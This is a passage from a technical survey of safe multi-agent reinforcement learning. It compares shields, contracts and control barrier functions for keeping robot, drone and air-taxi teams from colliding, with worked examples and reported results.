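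If each robot can move in four directions or stay in place, two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have about 9.8 million. The number of joint positions also grows, so on a map with 50 free cells, the algorithm has to consider 62,500 combinations of joint position and joint action for two robots and about 3.9 billion for four. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on any of their grid maps.

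Factored shielding gives each region of the map its own shield. In the corridor, one shield monitors cells 1 to 3 and another monitors cells 4 to 6. A robot can cross the border only if both shields allow it to leave one and join the other. If the orange robot tries to enter cell 3 while the blue robot stays there, the shield for cells 1 to 3 blocks the move and the orange robot waits in cell 4. The shield for cells 4 to 6 must therefore keep other robots out of cell 4 until the orange robot has left.

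ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared both kinds of shield on four maps, each with two robots. Each factored shield monitored a three-by-three block of cells. The robots trained for 1,000 episodes with CQ-learning, an algorithm in which they act independently except where it detects conflicts. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Steps, no shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shields |
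|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions. On three of the four maps, the central shield also led to shorter trips than training without a shield, possibly because it removed actions that disturb learning. Factored shields made trips slightly longer than the central shield did, and on the MIT map they cut the reward from 74 to 38. Robots that learned independently with larger collision penalties instead of a shield still collided and took longer to arrive, and on two maps some stopped pursuing their targets.

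Factored shields also worked in two four-agent navigation tasks where a central shield was infeasible. Over 20,000 training episodes, shielded agents had no collisions, while unshielded agents had about 207 in one task and 14,419 in the other. The unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that the division into regions was done by hand and saves computation only if few robots are in the same region at once. If ten robots can meet in one region, its shield has to account for the joint actions of all ten.

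### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders also cause needless waiting. If one robot drives behind another, the shield for the rear robot's region may have no information about whether the front robot will be allowed to move on, so it stops the rear robot as a precaution.

In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) let the shields follow the robots instead. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When robots come close, their shields merge into one that has access to all their states and actions, and when the robots separate, the merged shield splits again. The method computes each shield by solving a game of only k steps, and recomputes it when it expires or a robot is about to leave the area it covers. If the whole team gathers in one place, all the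 shields merge into a central shield, with the same computational problem.

On grid maps with four robots, dynamic and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but robots with dynamic shields needed fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues then tested up to 12 agents with momentum in an unbounded space, where factored shields could not be computed in advance. In a task that required agents to spread out over a set of targets, 12 agents with dynamic shields had no collisions and a mean reward of −129. With collision penalties instead of shields, they averaged 38 collisions and a reward of −141. Barrier functions also prevented all collisions, with a mean reward of −138. With four agents, barrier functions did slightly better than dynamic shields.

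The short horizon weakens the guarantee. If a shield checks two steps ahead but a robot needs three steps to brake, the shield can allow an action that makes a collision unavoidable on the third step, leaving the next shield with no safe action. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that dynamic shields do not guarantee lasting safety. Xiao and colleagues prove that some shield always covers the next k steps, but not that each new shield will have a safe action available. Model predictive shielding addresses this gap by allowing a step only if a backup policy can keep the robots safe afterwards.

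### What is lost when a shield is split

Merged shields still need information from several robots at every step. Robots that cannot communicate each need their own action mask, a list of the actions the robot may currently choose. Splitting a central shield into separate masks can rule out good joint actions.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. At a roundabout entry, 1 could mean "go" and 0 "wait". Suppose the team gets the most reward when the first agent goes and the second waits (1, 0).

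| | Second agent: 0 | Second agent: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: 0 | safe | safe |
| First agent: 1 | safe, highest reward | unsafe |

A central shield allows all three safe pairs: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If each car instead has its own mask, which must be safe whatever the other car does, neither may choose 1, because the other might also choose 1. Only (0, 0) is left, so both cars wait forever.

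The masks can be less strict. If the first agent may choose 0 or 1 and the second only 0, both possible pairs are safe and (1, 0) is available again, but (0, 1) is excluded. No pair of independent masks can allow all three safe pairs, because both agents would then be free to choose 1 at the same time. Independent masks exclude more safe joint actions as the team grows. If at most one of four cars may go, there are five safe joint actions, and independent masks can allow at most two of them at any moment.

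*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield in this way. As Adalat and colleagues describe the method, it starts from one safe joint action in each situation and adds actions to the masks as long as every combination stays safe. In several tasks, the separate masks performed about as well as the central shield. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one with momentum, compared with thousands during training without a shield. However, the method needs a central shield to start from, so it does not avoid the computation required to build one.

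### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by letting each agent's shield rely on guarantees from other agents. They use a platoon of ten cars in one lane. The front car drives randomly, and an agent controls each of the nine followers. Once a second, each follower brakes, accelerates or holds its speed. The gap between neighboring cars must always stay above 0 m and below 200 m.

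No shield exists for a follower that has information only about its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, because the car behind might hit the follower. In this model, a collision leaves both cars stationary and uncontrollable, so the follower could no longer keep the right distance from the car ahead.

The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from program verification. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without any assumptions, that it will not hit the car ahead. The next car's shield can use that guarantee to prove its own, and so on up to the front. Each guarantee depends only on those already proved. The cars do not need to communicate on the road.

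Separate shields take much less computation than a central one. At a resolution of 1 m and 1 m/s, with speeds from −10 to 20 m/s, there are about 190,000 combinations of two speeds and a gap for one follower, and about 1.2 billion joint states for a platoon of three cars. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, a shield for one follower took 6.5 seconds, and all nine followers could use it.

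The promises also simplify learning. A shielded car will not be hit from behind, so its situation depends only on the cars ahead. The followers can therefore learn one at a time from front to back, each training behind cars whose policies no longer change. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. The score is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, and lower is better.

| Method | Cost | Average gap | Safe by construction |
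|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions with shields | 71,871 | about 80 m | Yes |
| Cascading learning with shields | 26,435 | about 29 m | Yes |
| Best MAPPO policy, no shield | 16,854 | about 19 m | No |

The best MAPPO policy kept the smallest gaps by having its cars drive close enough to risk a crash. Most other MAPPO runs did much worse, often with costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for violations. The extra 10 m per gap is not due to the shield alone, since the two methods also used different learning algorithms. A single shielded policy controlling all nine followers did only slightly better than random actions.

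Ordered promises also worked in a simulated chemical plant with ten connected storage units, where computing the shields took less than a second. But an engineer has to supply the promises, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". The order also needs a starting point. If cars fill the ring of a roundabout, each one has another car behind it, so there is no last car to make the first promise.

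### Contracts that are certified together

If every promise depends on another, the reasoning can be circular and prove nothing. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking all the promises at once. In their method, a contract is a set of promises, one per agent, each written in temporal logic. Together, the promises must imply the team's safety rule. In the two-agent example, the contract might be "the second agent always chooses 0", which allows the first agent to choose 1.

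To check a contract, an algorithm combines the states of the environment with one automaton for each promise. It looks for the largest set W of these combined states in which no promise has been broken and each agent i has a non-empty mask Rᵢ, such that

every joint action in R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ leads only to states in W.

This resembles the search for a winning region, except that the safe joint actions must come from independent masks. If the starting state is in W, the contract is certified. Each agent can then choose any action its mask allows, because every combination keeps the team inside W and satisfies all the promises.

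In one simulated task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without a contract, the masks must keep the runner safe whatever the holders do, so they have to keep it out of the doorways. If both holders commit by contract to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the masks can let it through.

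Several contracts may be safe, but some lead to better teamwork than others. The method therefore certifies a library of contracts before training and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler learns by playing.) The team trains under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the average return. The next contract is the one with the highest value of

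μ + β · √( ln(1 + N_total) / N ),

where μ is the contract's average return, N is the number of blocks it has had, N_total is the sum of these numbers over all contracts, and β sets how much the algorithm explores. Older blocks count for less, because the policies keep improving. With β = 1, a contract with an average of 8 over nine blocks scores 8.52, and one with an average of 7 over a single block scores 8.55, so the second gets another try. Contracts change only between episodes, and each is safe, so the search itself cannot cause a violation in the model.

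Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments.

| Task | Agents | Safety rule | Contracts checked | Contracts certified | Ordinary masks exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-track railway | 2 | No train is deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Foraging | 2 | No failed attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Car platoon | 2 | Every gap stays within limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
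| Route connection | 2 | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse | 2 | Empty robots give way in the queue | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure plates | 3 | The runner has a way back | 2 | 1 | No |

The paper compares 15 algorithms: eight without shields, including MAPPO and Lagrangian methods, five with ordinary shields, and two with contracts. Each setting had three runs of a million steps. In tasks where ordinary masks exist, contracts led to higher returns, approaching those of a shielded learner that controls all the agents centrally. In the other three tasks, ordinary masks cannot enforce the chosen rule, so separate shields were possible only with contracts. The paper presents returns as learning curves and bases its claim of zero violations under contracts on the proof.

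The tests provide less evidence about the bandit, which had only one certified contract to choose from in the pressure-plate task. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe policy remains available if some contract in the library allows it, but not that the bandit will find that contract. The agents act separately, but the check beforehand covers the joint states of the whole team, a scaling problem that ordered promises avoid. No test had more than three agents.

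### When each robot sees only part of the scene

A robot can use a mask only if it can work out which one applies. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out that earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information, which most real tasks do not allow.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each robot a shield that keeps a list of the situations compatible with what the robot has seen so far. The robot may take only actions that are safe in every situation on the list. If no such action exists, the shield fails.

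In tests on four-by-four grids with nine blocked cells, robots chose at random among the permitted actions. Without a shield, collisions occurred in 73% of runs with two robots and 97% of runs with three. With the less cautious of two shields, there were no collisions.

| Robots | How far each robot sees | Shield fails | All robots reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 93% |
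| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | Nothing | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41% | 26% |

The more cautious shield never failed, but it made the robots stand still so often that on these grids at most 6% of runs succeeded with two robots and at most 1% with three. With three robots that see one cell, the designer has to choose between a shield that often fails to produce an answer and one that almost never lets the team finish. A real robot would need a fallback for when the shield fails.

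### The limits of a discrete model

All these guarantees depend on the model being accurate, and even the model of the corridor can be wrong. Suppose it tracks only the distance between the robots and leaves out the end walls. With the blue robot in cell 1 and the orange robot in cell 2, the model predicts that both can move left and stay one cell apart. In reality, the wall stops the blue robot, and the orange robot drives into the blue one.

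Learned models make such errors likely. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the known dynamics with a neural network trained on simulated experience, the safety rate fell below 100%, though it stayed above 90% with four and eight agents. The rate appears to be the share of time steps without a collision, so 90% would mean a collision in one step out of ten. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned model can undermine the guarantee. In *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, Melcer likewise claims to prevent all violations only where a model is available, and describes work on settings without one as ongoing.

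Cars and drones move continuously, so a shield needs an abstraction that divides their positions and speeds into cells. To be safe, the abstraction must include every cell the vehicle could reach. With cells 1 m long and ten steps a second, a car at a steady 50 km/h advances one or two cells per step, depending on where in its cell it started. After ten steps, the abstraction places the car anywhere from 10 to 20 cells ahead, so the shield must keep that whole stretch clear, although the real car has moved 13.9 m.

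Cells of 10 cm reduce the stretch to about 1 m, but they multiply the number of joint positions for two cars on a flat map by 10,000, and headings and speeds add further dimensions. The platoon needs three numbers per follower, so it suits a shield much better than free driving on a roundabout. Brorholt and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work, and Adalat and colleagues assume a finite abstraction that is exact for their safety rules.

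## Barrier functions that correct unsafe motion

Barrier functions work directly with continuous positions, speeds and accelerations, so they do not need the discrete model that a shield does. They limit how fast a team may use up its safety margin. The basic version assumes that the robots know their positions exactly, but the probabilistic certificates of Luo and colleagues apply such a limit to robots with uncertain positions.

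### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Suppose the joint state x of the team changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u contains the controls of all the robots. Let h(x) be a safety margin that is nonnegative in the states where the team should stay. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if every such state has at least one permitted control u with

ḣ(x, u) + κ(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under u, and κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. As the margin shrinks to zero, so does the rate at which it may decrease, so a team that starts with h ≥ 0 and always obeys the condition stays safe. With κ(h) = γh and γ = 1 per second, at least 37% of the margin remains after one second. If a gust pushes the team out of the safe set, h and κ(h) become negative, and the condition requires the margin to increase.

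Digital controllers act in time steps, for which the condition becomes

h(xₜ₊₁) − h(xₜ) + α·h(xₜ) ≥ 0, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

With α = 0.1, the team may lose at most a tenth of its margin in one step. The continuous condition is linear in the control u, which makes it easy to optimise. The discrete condition is usually nonlinear, because u affects h through the next state. Many controllers therefore use the continuous condition and recalculate u many times a second, which leaves a small gap in the guarantee between updates.

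The hard part is finding a valid h. The distance between two robots minus the minimum distance does not work if the robots need time to brake, since they can have a positive margin and still be unable to stop. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, include the braking distance:

hᵢⱼ = √( 2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D) ) − v.

Two robots a distance d apart approach each other at speed v and must stay at least D apart. Their maximum accelerations are aᵢ and aⱼ. If both brake fully, the highest closing speed from which they can still stop at distance D is √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D)), and h is this speed minus v. Wang and colleagues use κ(h) = γh³.

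For example, two drones 1.5 m apart fly straight at each other. Each can brake at 0.5 m/s², the minimum distance is 0.5 m, and γ is 1 in these units.

| Closing speed | Margin h | Limit on the drones' combined acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.91 m/s | May speed up towards each other by up to 0.41 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.41 m/s | Must brake by at least 0.64 m/s² |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.21 m/s | Must brake by at least 0.84 m/s² |
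| 1.41 m/s | 0 | Must brake by 1 m/s², the most they can |

### The smallest sufficient correction

A learned policy proposes a control ûᵢ for each robot. As in the probabilistic version, the safety filter then solves a quadratic program that minimises

Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖²

subject to the barrier condition for every pair and each robot's maximum acceleration.

At a closing speed of 1 m/s, the two drones must together brake by at least 0.64 m/s². If the policy proposes that both hold their speed, the program makes each brake by 0.32 m/s². If it proposes braking one by 0.5 m/s² and the other by 0.2 m/s², the total of 0.7 m/s² is enough, so the program changes nothing.

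The program does not depend on the source of the proposed motions. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes how the Robotarium, a swarm-robotics laboratory that researchers use remotely, applies barrier certificates to its users' own controllers. Wang and colleagues tested their filter on eight small wheeled robots that had to swap places in a confined space. The original controllers drove each robot straight towards its target through the crowded centre, without accounting for the others. With the filter, all eight robots reached their targets without a collision.

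### Dividing a condition between two robots

A central program for 100 robots has to handle up to 4,950 pairs. Wang and colleagues first reduce this number by calculating a distance beyond which two robots cannot break their condition in the next moment, whatever they do, and constraining only the pairs closer than that.

They then divide each remaining constraint between the two robots. Let Δp = pᵢ − pⱼ be the relative position. The barrier condition for the pair has the form −Δp · (uᵢ − uⱼ) ≤ b, where b depends only on the robots' positions, velocities and limits. Each robot receives a share of b in proportion to its maximum acceleration:

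−Δp · uᵢ ≤ b · aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ) and Δp · uⱼ ≤ b · aⱼ / (aᵢ + aⱼ).

Adding the two inequalities gives the original condition, so the pair is safe if each robot satisfies its own inequality. A robot that can accelerate at 2 m/s² takes 80% of the braking when it meets one that can manage only 0.5 m/s². An equal division could require 1.25 m/s² from the weaker robot, which is beyond its limit.

Each robot now solves a program with two unknowns, however large the team is. Wang and colleagues measured the computing time per update on a laptop.

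| Program | 20 robots | 60 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 11.8 ms | 28.8 ms | 238.3 ms |
| One per robot | 6.0 ms | 6.0 ms | 8.1 ms |

Fixed shares also rule out some safe joint actions. If one drone brakes at 0.5 m/s² and the other at 0.2 m/s², the total is enough, but the second drone is below its share of 0.32 m/s² and has to brake harder. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of 20 robots swapping places across a circle, robots with separate programs started to avoid each other earlier, slowed down more near their neighbours and took longer to finish than with the central program.

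A relaxed version avoids some of this caution by letting the program multiply κ(h) by a factor of at least 1 for each neighbour, with a penalty in the objective. The robots can then approach each other faster, but the permitted rate still falls to zero at the boundary, so the guarantee remains. In a simulation with two robots, the filter changed the controls for 2.9 seconds with relaxation, compared with 4.5 seconds without it.

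The robots' shares of the required braking must add up to the whole. If two drones need 0.64 m/s² of braking between them and each assumes its share is 40%, together they brake by only 0.51 m/s². *GJK-CBF* (2026), which extends barrier functions to robots of any convex shape, gives one robot a share β and the other 1 − β, and its guarantee depends on perfect communication. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, had already compared three ways to divide the condition between unequal robots. In one of them, a robot doesn't need to know its neighbours' acceleration limits in advance, because it can estimate those limits from the neighbours' motion.

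*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) also uses complementary shares but builds its barrier from a margin h that depends only on position. Acceleration does not immediately affect ḣ, so the method uses the barrier ψ = ḣ + λh, whose rate of change does depend on acceleration. Exponential barrier functions, a common choice for drones, follow a similar pattern. This construction works for many kinds of robot, but it does not by itself ensure that they can brake as hard as the condition requires.

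### Why safe pairs do not make a safe team

Three drones are in line in a narrow corridor, 1.5 m apart. The middle one hovers while the outer two fly towards it at 1.1 m/s. They have the same limits as before, so each outer drone has 1 m in which to stop. Each pair is safe when considered separately. An outer drone and the middle one are closing at 0.31 m/s below their safe limit. The two outer drones, which are 3 m apart and closing at 2.2 m/s, are 0.04 m/s below theirs. If the middle drone backs away from an outer drone as it brakes, the pair needs only about 0.6 m to stop closing.

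The middle drone cannot back away from both outer drones at once. If it stays where it is, each outer drone has to stop without its help, which takes 1.21 m. If it moves towards one of them, it makes the conflict with that drone worse. Every pair satisfies its margin, but at least one pair will come closer than the minimum distance whatever the drones do.

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, use the established term "leaky corner" for states that lie inside the safe set of every pair of vehicles but outside the safe set of the whole team. In one of their examples, three air taxis start in states that are safe for every pair but still come too close, even though all three try to avoid each other. Finding leaky corners exactly would require analysing three or more vehicles at once, which is impractical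 because there are too many possible combinations. Choi and colleagues call finding them without a full new analysis an open problem.

The quadratic program may have no solution where the boundaries of several safety constraints meet. Wang and colleagues handle this with a more cautious barrier that keeps emergency braking available. The program can also have no solution while a collision is still avoidable, because assigning each robot a fixed share of the avoidance effort rules out some safe combinations of motions. For example, when two drones approach a third from opposite sides, equal shares require the middle drone to accelerate away from both, which it cannot do.

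Even when the program has a solution, that solution may be to stand still. Two robots that each need to pass through the other's position can stop face to face, since any move towards their goals would break the condition. Random sidesteps might send both the same way, so Wang and colleagues instead shift every blocked robot's control to its left, which makes the robots circle each other clockwise. They prove that this gets a robot moving again if its set of permitted controls still has some room. The method does not help a robot with no room left, and robots may also keep moving without ever reaching their goals.

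### Layered Safe MARL

Choi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to keep the team out of situations where the barrier filter's constraints conflict. The learned policy plans routes that avoid meeting several neighbours at once, and the filter handles the remaining encounters.

The filter uses a barrier calculated by reachability analysis, a method for finding the states from which a system can still avoid harm. For two agents in relative state s, the value function is

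V(s) = max over both agents' actions of the smallest distance they will ever have.

The pair can still avoid a violation if V(s) is at least the minimum distance r_safety, so the barrier is B(s) = V(s) − r_safety. Unlike the braking formula, this calculation also works for an air taxi in winged flight, which cannot stop and has to turn away. The relative state of two air taxis consists of five numbers, and a computer with one graphics card calculated V before any flight in under an hour.

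In flight, both agents solve the same optimization problem to find the smallest change to their two proposed actions that satisfies the condition, rather than dividing the condition between them. Each then carries out its own part. This requires each agent to know its neighbour's proposed action, and both to cooperate.

A second value function, V_worst, assumes that the neighbour acts in the worst possible way. Choi and colleagues use it to define the conflict range, the smallest distance r_conflict beyond which V_worst is always at least r_safety. An agent outside another agent's conflict range can avoid that agent whatever it does. If an agent is safe with each neighbour taken separately and at most one neighbour is within the range, the agent can coordinate with that neighbour while the others stay away without its help.

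For the air taxis, the conflict range is 4,600 feet for a minimum distance of 2,200 feet. For small drones with a minimum distance of 0.5 m, Choi and colleagues give a conflict range of 1 m. That range is too short in some states, because two drones that meet head-on at their top speed of 1 m/s each would need 2.5 m to brake and could not dodge sideways within 1 m either.

Choi and colleagues also point out that the analysis holds only from one agent's viewpoint. Two agents avoiding a third may steer into each other, and the method has no formal guarantee for encounters between more than two agents.

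When several neighbours are close, the filter considers only the one with the smallest B. This avoids conflicting constraints in the program, but it leaves the learned policy to avoid the other neighbours. Two drones also may not select each other. If drone 2 is the most urgent threat to drone 1, but drone 3 is the most urgent threat to drone 2, drone 1 plans a joint correction that drone 2 may not carry out.

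### Training with the filter

A filter that is active from the start can stop the agents from finding good routes. Choi and colleagues therefore use a curriculum, which makes the task harder during training. The first half of training has no filter or safety penalty. The filter then starts with a minimum distance of zero, and the conflict range grows as this distance increases to its full value.

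In this second half, an agent also receives a penalty if at least two neighbours are within its conflict range. Each neighbour j that is getting closer adds

(r_conflict − dⱼ) · dⱼ · vⱼ,

where dⱼ is its distance and vⱼ its closing speed. With a range of 1 m, a neighbour 0.8 m away that closes at 0.5 m/s adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, and one 0.6 m away at the same closing speed adds 0.12. If the first neighbour leaves the range, the penalty drops from 0.20 to zero, even though the second is still close. The filter can deal with one neighbour, so the policy has no reason to avoid it.

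Choi and colleagues compared nine ways of training policies. In one simulated test, each of six drones had to pass through two shared waypoints and then reach a third of its own. The barrier-function filter was active for every policy during this test and prevented all violations.

| Training | Waypoints reached, out of 3 | Potential conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% |
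| Filter, no penalty | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Filter, penalty for each correction | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Filter, penalty for several neighbours | 2.42 | 15.1% |

Penalising every correction, as Pfrommer and colleagues do for single robots, produced the fewest conflicts, but the drones became too cautious and reached the fewest waypoints. The penalty for several neighbours matters more in larger groups. With three drones, the policy trained without any penalty reached slightly more waypoints (2.78 against 2.71) and was slightly faster. The curriculum had a larger effect in that test, where a policy trained with the filter but without the curriculum or any penalty reached only 2.17 waypoints.

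### Tests with more drones, real drones and air taxis

Choi and colleagues also compared the layered method with an exponential barrier and with DG-PPO, which learns a barrier function and a policy together. All three methods trained with four simulated drones. In the harder test, eight drones started in one line and had to reach randomly ordered goals in a parallel line. A near-collision here means a distance below the required minimum of 0.5 m, with or without contact.

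| Method | Near-collisions, 4 drones | Near-collisions, 8 drones | Goals reached, 8 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 0.04% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Exponential barrier | 0% | 8.8% | 93% |
| Layered method | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the recorded flight data. With four drones, the methods were almost equally safe, and the difference appeared only when the team was larger than in training. DG-PPO was at a disadvantage because it learns without a model of the drones, while the layered method calculates its barrier from an exact model. Each result comes from 25 runs, so a method with no near-collisions in the test could still have them in up to 11% of runs, at 95% confidence.

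Three physical Crazyflie drones had to fly through two shared waypoints and land at separate places. They took 12.95 seconds with the layered policy and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second policy took longer because, during the flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing, and it had to come round again. Choi and colleagues report only one time for each policy, so the twofold difference may be partly due to chance. One laptop ran all the policies, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the test did not include errors from onboard sensors.

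The filter did not prevent all violations among simulated air taxis, which were required to stay 1,500 feet apart. In one scenario, eight taxis merged into a single corridor towards San Francisco. In another, 16 taxis flew along two crossing corridors.

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
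| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Layered method | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The layered method cut travel times by a third in both scenarios compared with training without a filter. It also cut near-collisions by more than half in the merging scenario, but barely reduced them at the crossing. Training with the filter but no penalty more than doubled near-collisions at the crossing. A filter that checks only pairs of taxis can thus let the policy rely on corrections that fail when several taxis meet. All of these results are for flight at a fixed altitude, and Choi and colleagues have not yet extended the method to three dimensions.

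### Learned barriers for large teams

Reachability analysis requires a known model and becomes impractical when the relative state has many dimensions. A neural network can instead learn the barrier from examples. Training penalizes the network whenever h is negative in a state labelled safe, is positive in a state labelled unsafe, or falls faster than the barrier condition allows.

GCBF+ and DG-PPO, both from the research group that developed Def-MARL, use graph neural networks to learn barrier functions. Each agent is a node that receives information only from neighbours within sensing range, so the same network can control teams much larger than the one it trained with. GCBF+ learns a barrier and a controller for agents with known dynamics. DG-PPO does not need the dynamics and also trains the policy to do its task well.

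The safety proof requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, but training checks it only in sampled states. A network with a very low average penalty can still violate the condition in a rare arrangement of several neighbours. Garg and colleagues therefore conclude that learned barriers guarantee safety in theory but not in practice. Learning a barrier avoids the need to design one by hand, but the result still needs verification, which is hardest for the large teams that make these methods attractive. DG-PPO's 9.1% near-collision rate with eight drones shows how much less safe a learned barrier can be in a new arrangement, although the figure comes from one test by the developers of a competing method.

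### Two recent combinations with reinforcement learning

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) divides the learning problem into two levels. At the upper level, each agent chooses a skill, which is a short manoeuvre with its own goal and time limit. For example, a car might slow down to let another car merge. An agent chooses a new skill when its current one ends, without waiting for the others. The policy that chooses the skills trains centrally on the whole team's reward.

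At the lower level, the quadratic program itself is the policy, so there is no separate proposal to correct. At every step, an agent looks for the action a and the slack e that minimise

aᵀHa + Fᵀa + w·e,

subject to the barrier conditions for all its neighbours and a condition that draws it towards the end state of the skill. The slack allows the agent to miss the second condition at a cost, but not the barrier conditions. A neural network chooses H, F, w and the strictness of each barrier according to the skill and what the agent observes. It can learn, for example, to brake early in one situation and late in another, while the program enforces the barriers during both training and use.

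In simulated road networks where many vehicles had conflicting routes, Ahmad and colleagues report that their method achieved success and safety rates of at least 95%, higher than the methods they compared it with. A 95% rate still allows one failure in 20 cases. The safety guarantee assumes that each constraint holds when it first appears, which may not be true of a car that comes into view late. It also requires the optimization program to have a solution, so conflicts between several neighbours remain a problem.

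Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, add a correction to a finished policy. They first train a team with MAPPO and then freeze the policy, so that its behaviour no longer changes while the safety part learns. A graph neural network supplies the correction:

u = u_policy + λ · u_correction.

The network learns to imitate the solutions to a quadratic program and also learns a barrier function with the discrete-time condition. Because dangerous states are rare, training draws a fixed share of its examples from a separate store of them. After training, the agents no longer solve the program. This saves computing time, but nothing enforces the barrier condition.

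Deng and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where agents have to spread out over a set of landmarks without coming too close to each other or to the edge.

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks reached |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| MAPPO with learned correction | 3.3% | 82.9% |

The correction removed about nine tenths of MAPPO's violations and only slightly reduced the share of landmarks reached, a better compromise than either cost-limited method. Deng and colleagues claim "zero-violation" safety, but their own table shows violations, and MACPO, which only limits an average cost, had a lower violation rate. What the rate measures is also unclear, because the paper defines it as one minus the share of landmarks reached, which would give 17% instead of 3.3%. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor frozen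 policy can trigger constant corrections and leave agents blocked in narrow passages.

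## Filters that keep a safe stop available

A barrier filter can have no safe control available when several neighbours impose conflicting conditions. If the filter checks only one step ahead, this can happen even with a single stationary obstacle.

### When a one-step barrier reacts too late

A car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary car and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 m to stop. Suppose the safety margin is the gap between the cars, and the filter lets the gap shrink by at most 20% per step of 0.1 s. The car covers 1 m per step, which is 20% of 5 m. The filter therefore doesn't intervene until the gap is down to 5 m, which is too short for the car to stop.

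One step later, the gap is 4 m and the condition permits only 0.8 m of travel. The car would have to slow to 8 m/s within a tenth of a second, a deceleration of 20 m/s². No control within the car's limits satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. Even if the car had braked fully from 5 m away, it would have hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

A stricter percentage helps only up to a point. At 6% per step, the filter would intervene at 16.7 m and never require a deceleration above 6 m/s². But the car would start braking at twice its stopping distance, and at 50 km/h the same 6% would require 8.3 m/s². The barrier of Wang and colleagues avoids this by including the braking distance. However, their formula treats robots as points that brake along the line between them, so it does not suit long vehicles in a bend.

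A filter is recursively feasible if having a safe control now ensures that it will have one at every later step. The 20% filter is not, because at 5 m it accepts a control that leaves it with no solution one step later. To be recursively feasible, a filter needs a subset of the safe set where, in every state, some permitted control passes the filter and every control that passes leads to another state in the subset.

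One way to obtain such a set is to choose a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. The filter then accepts an action only if the backup would still keep the team safe after that action.

### Model predictive shielding

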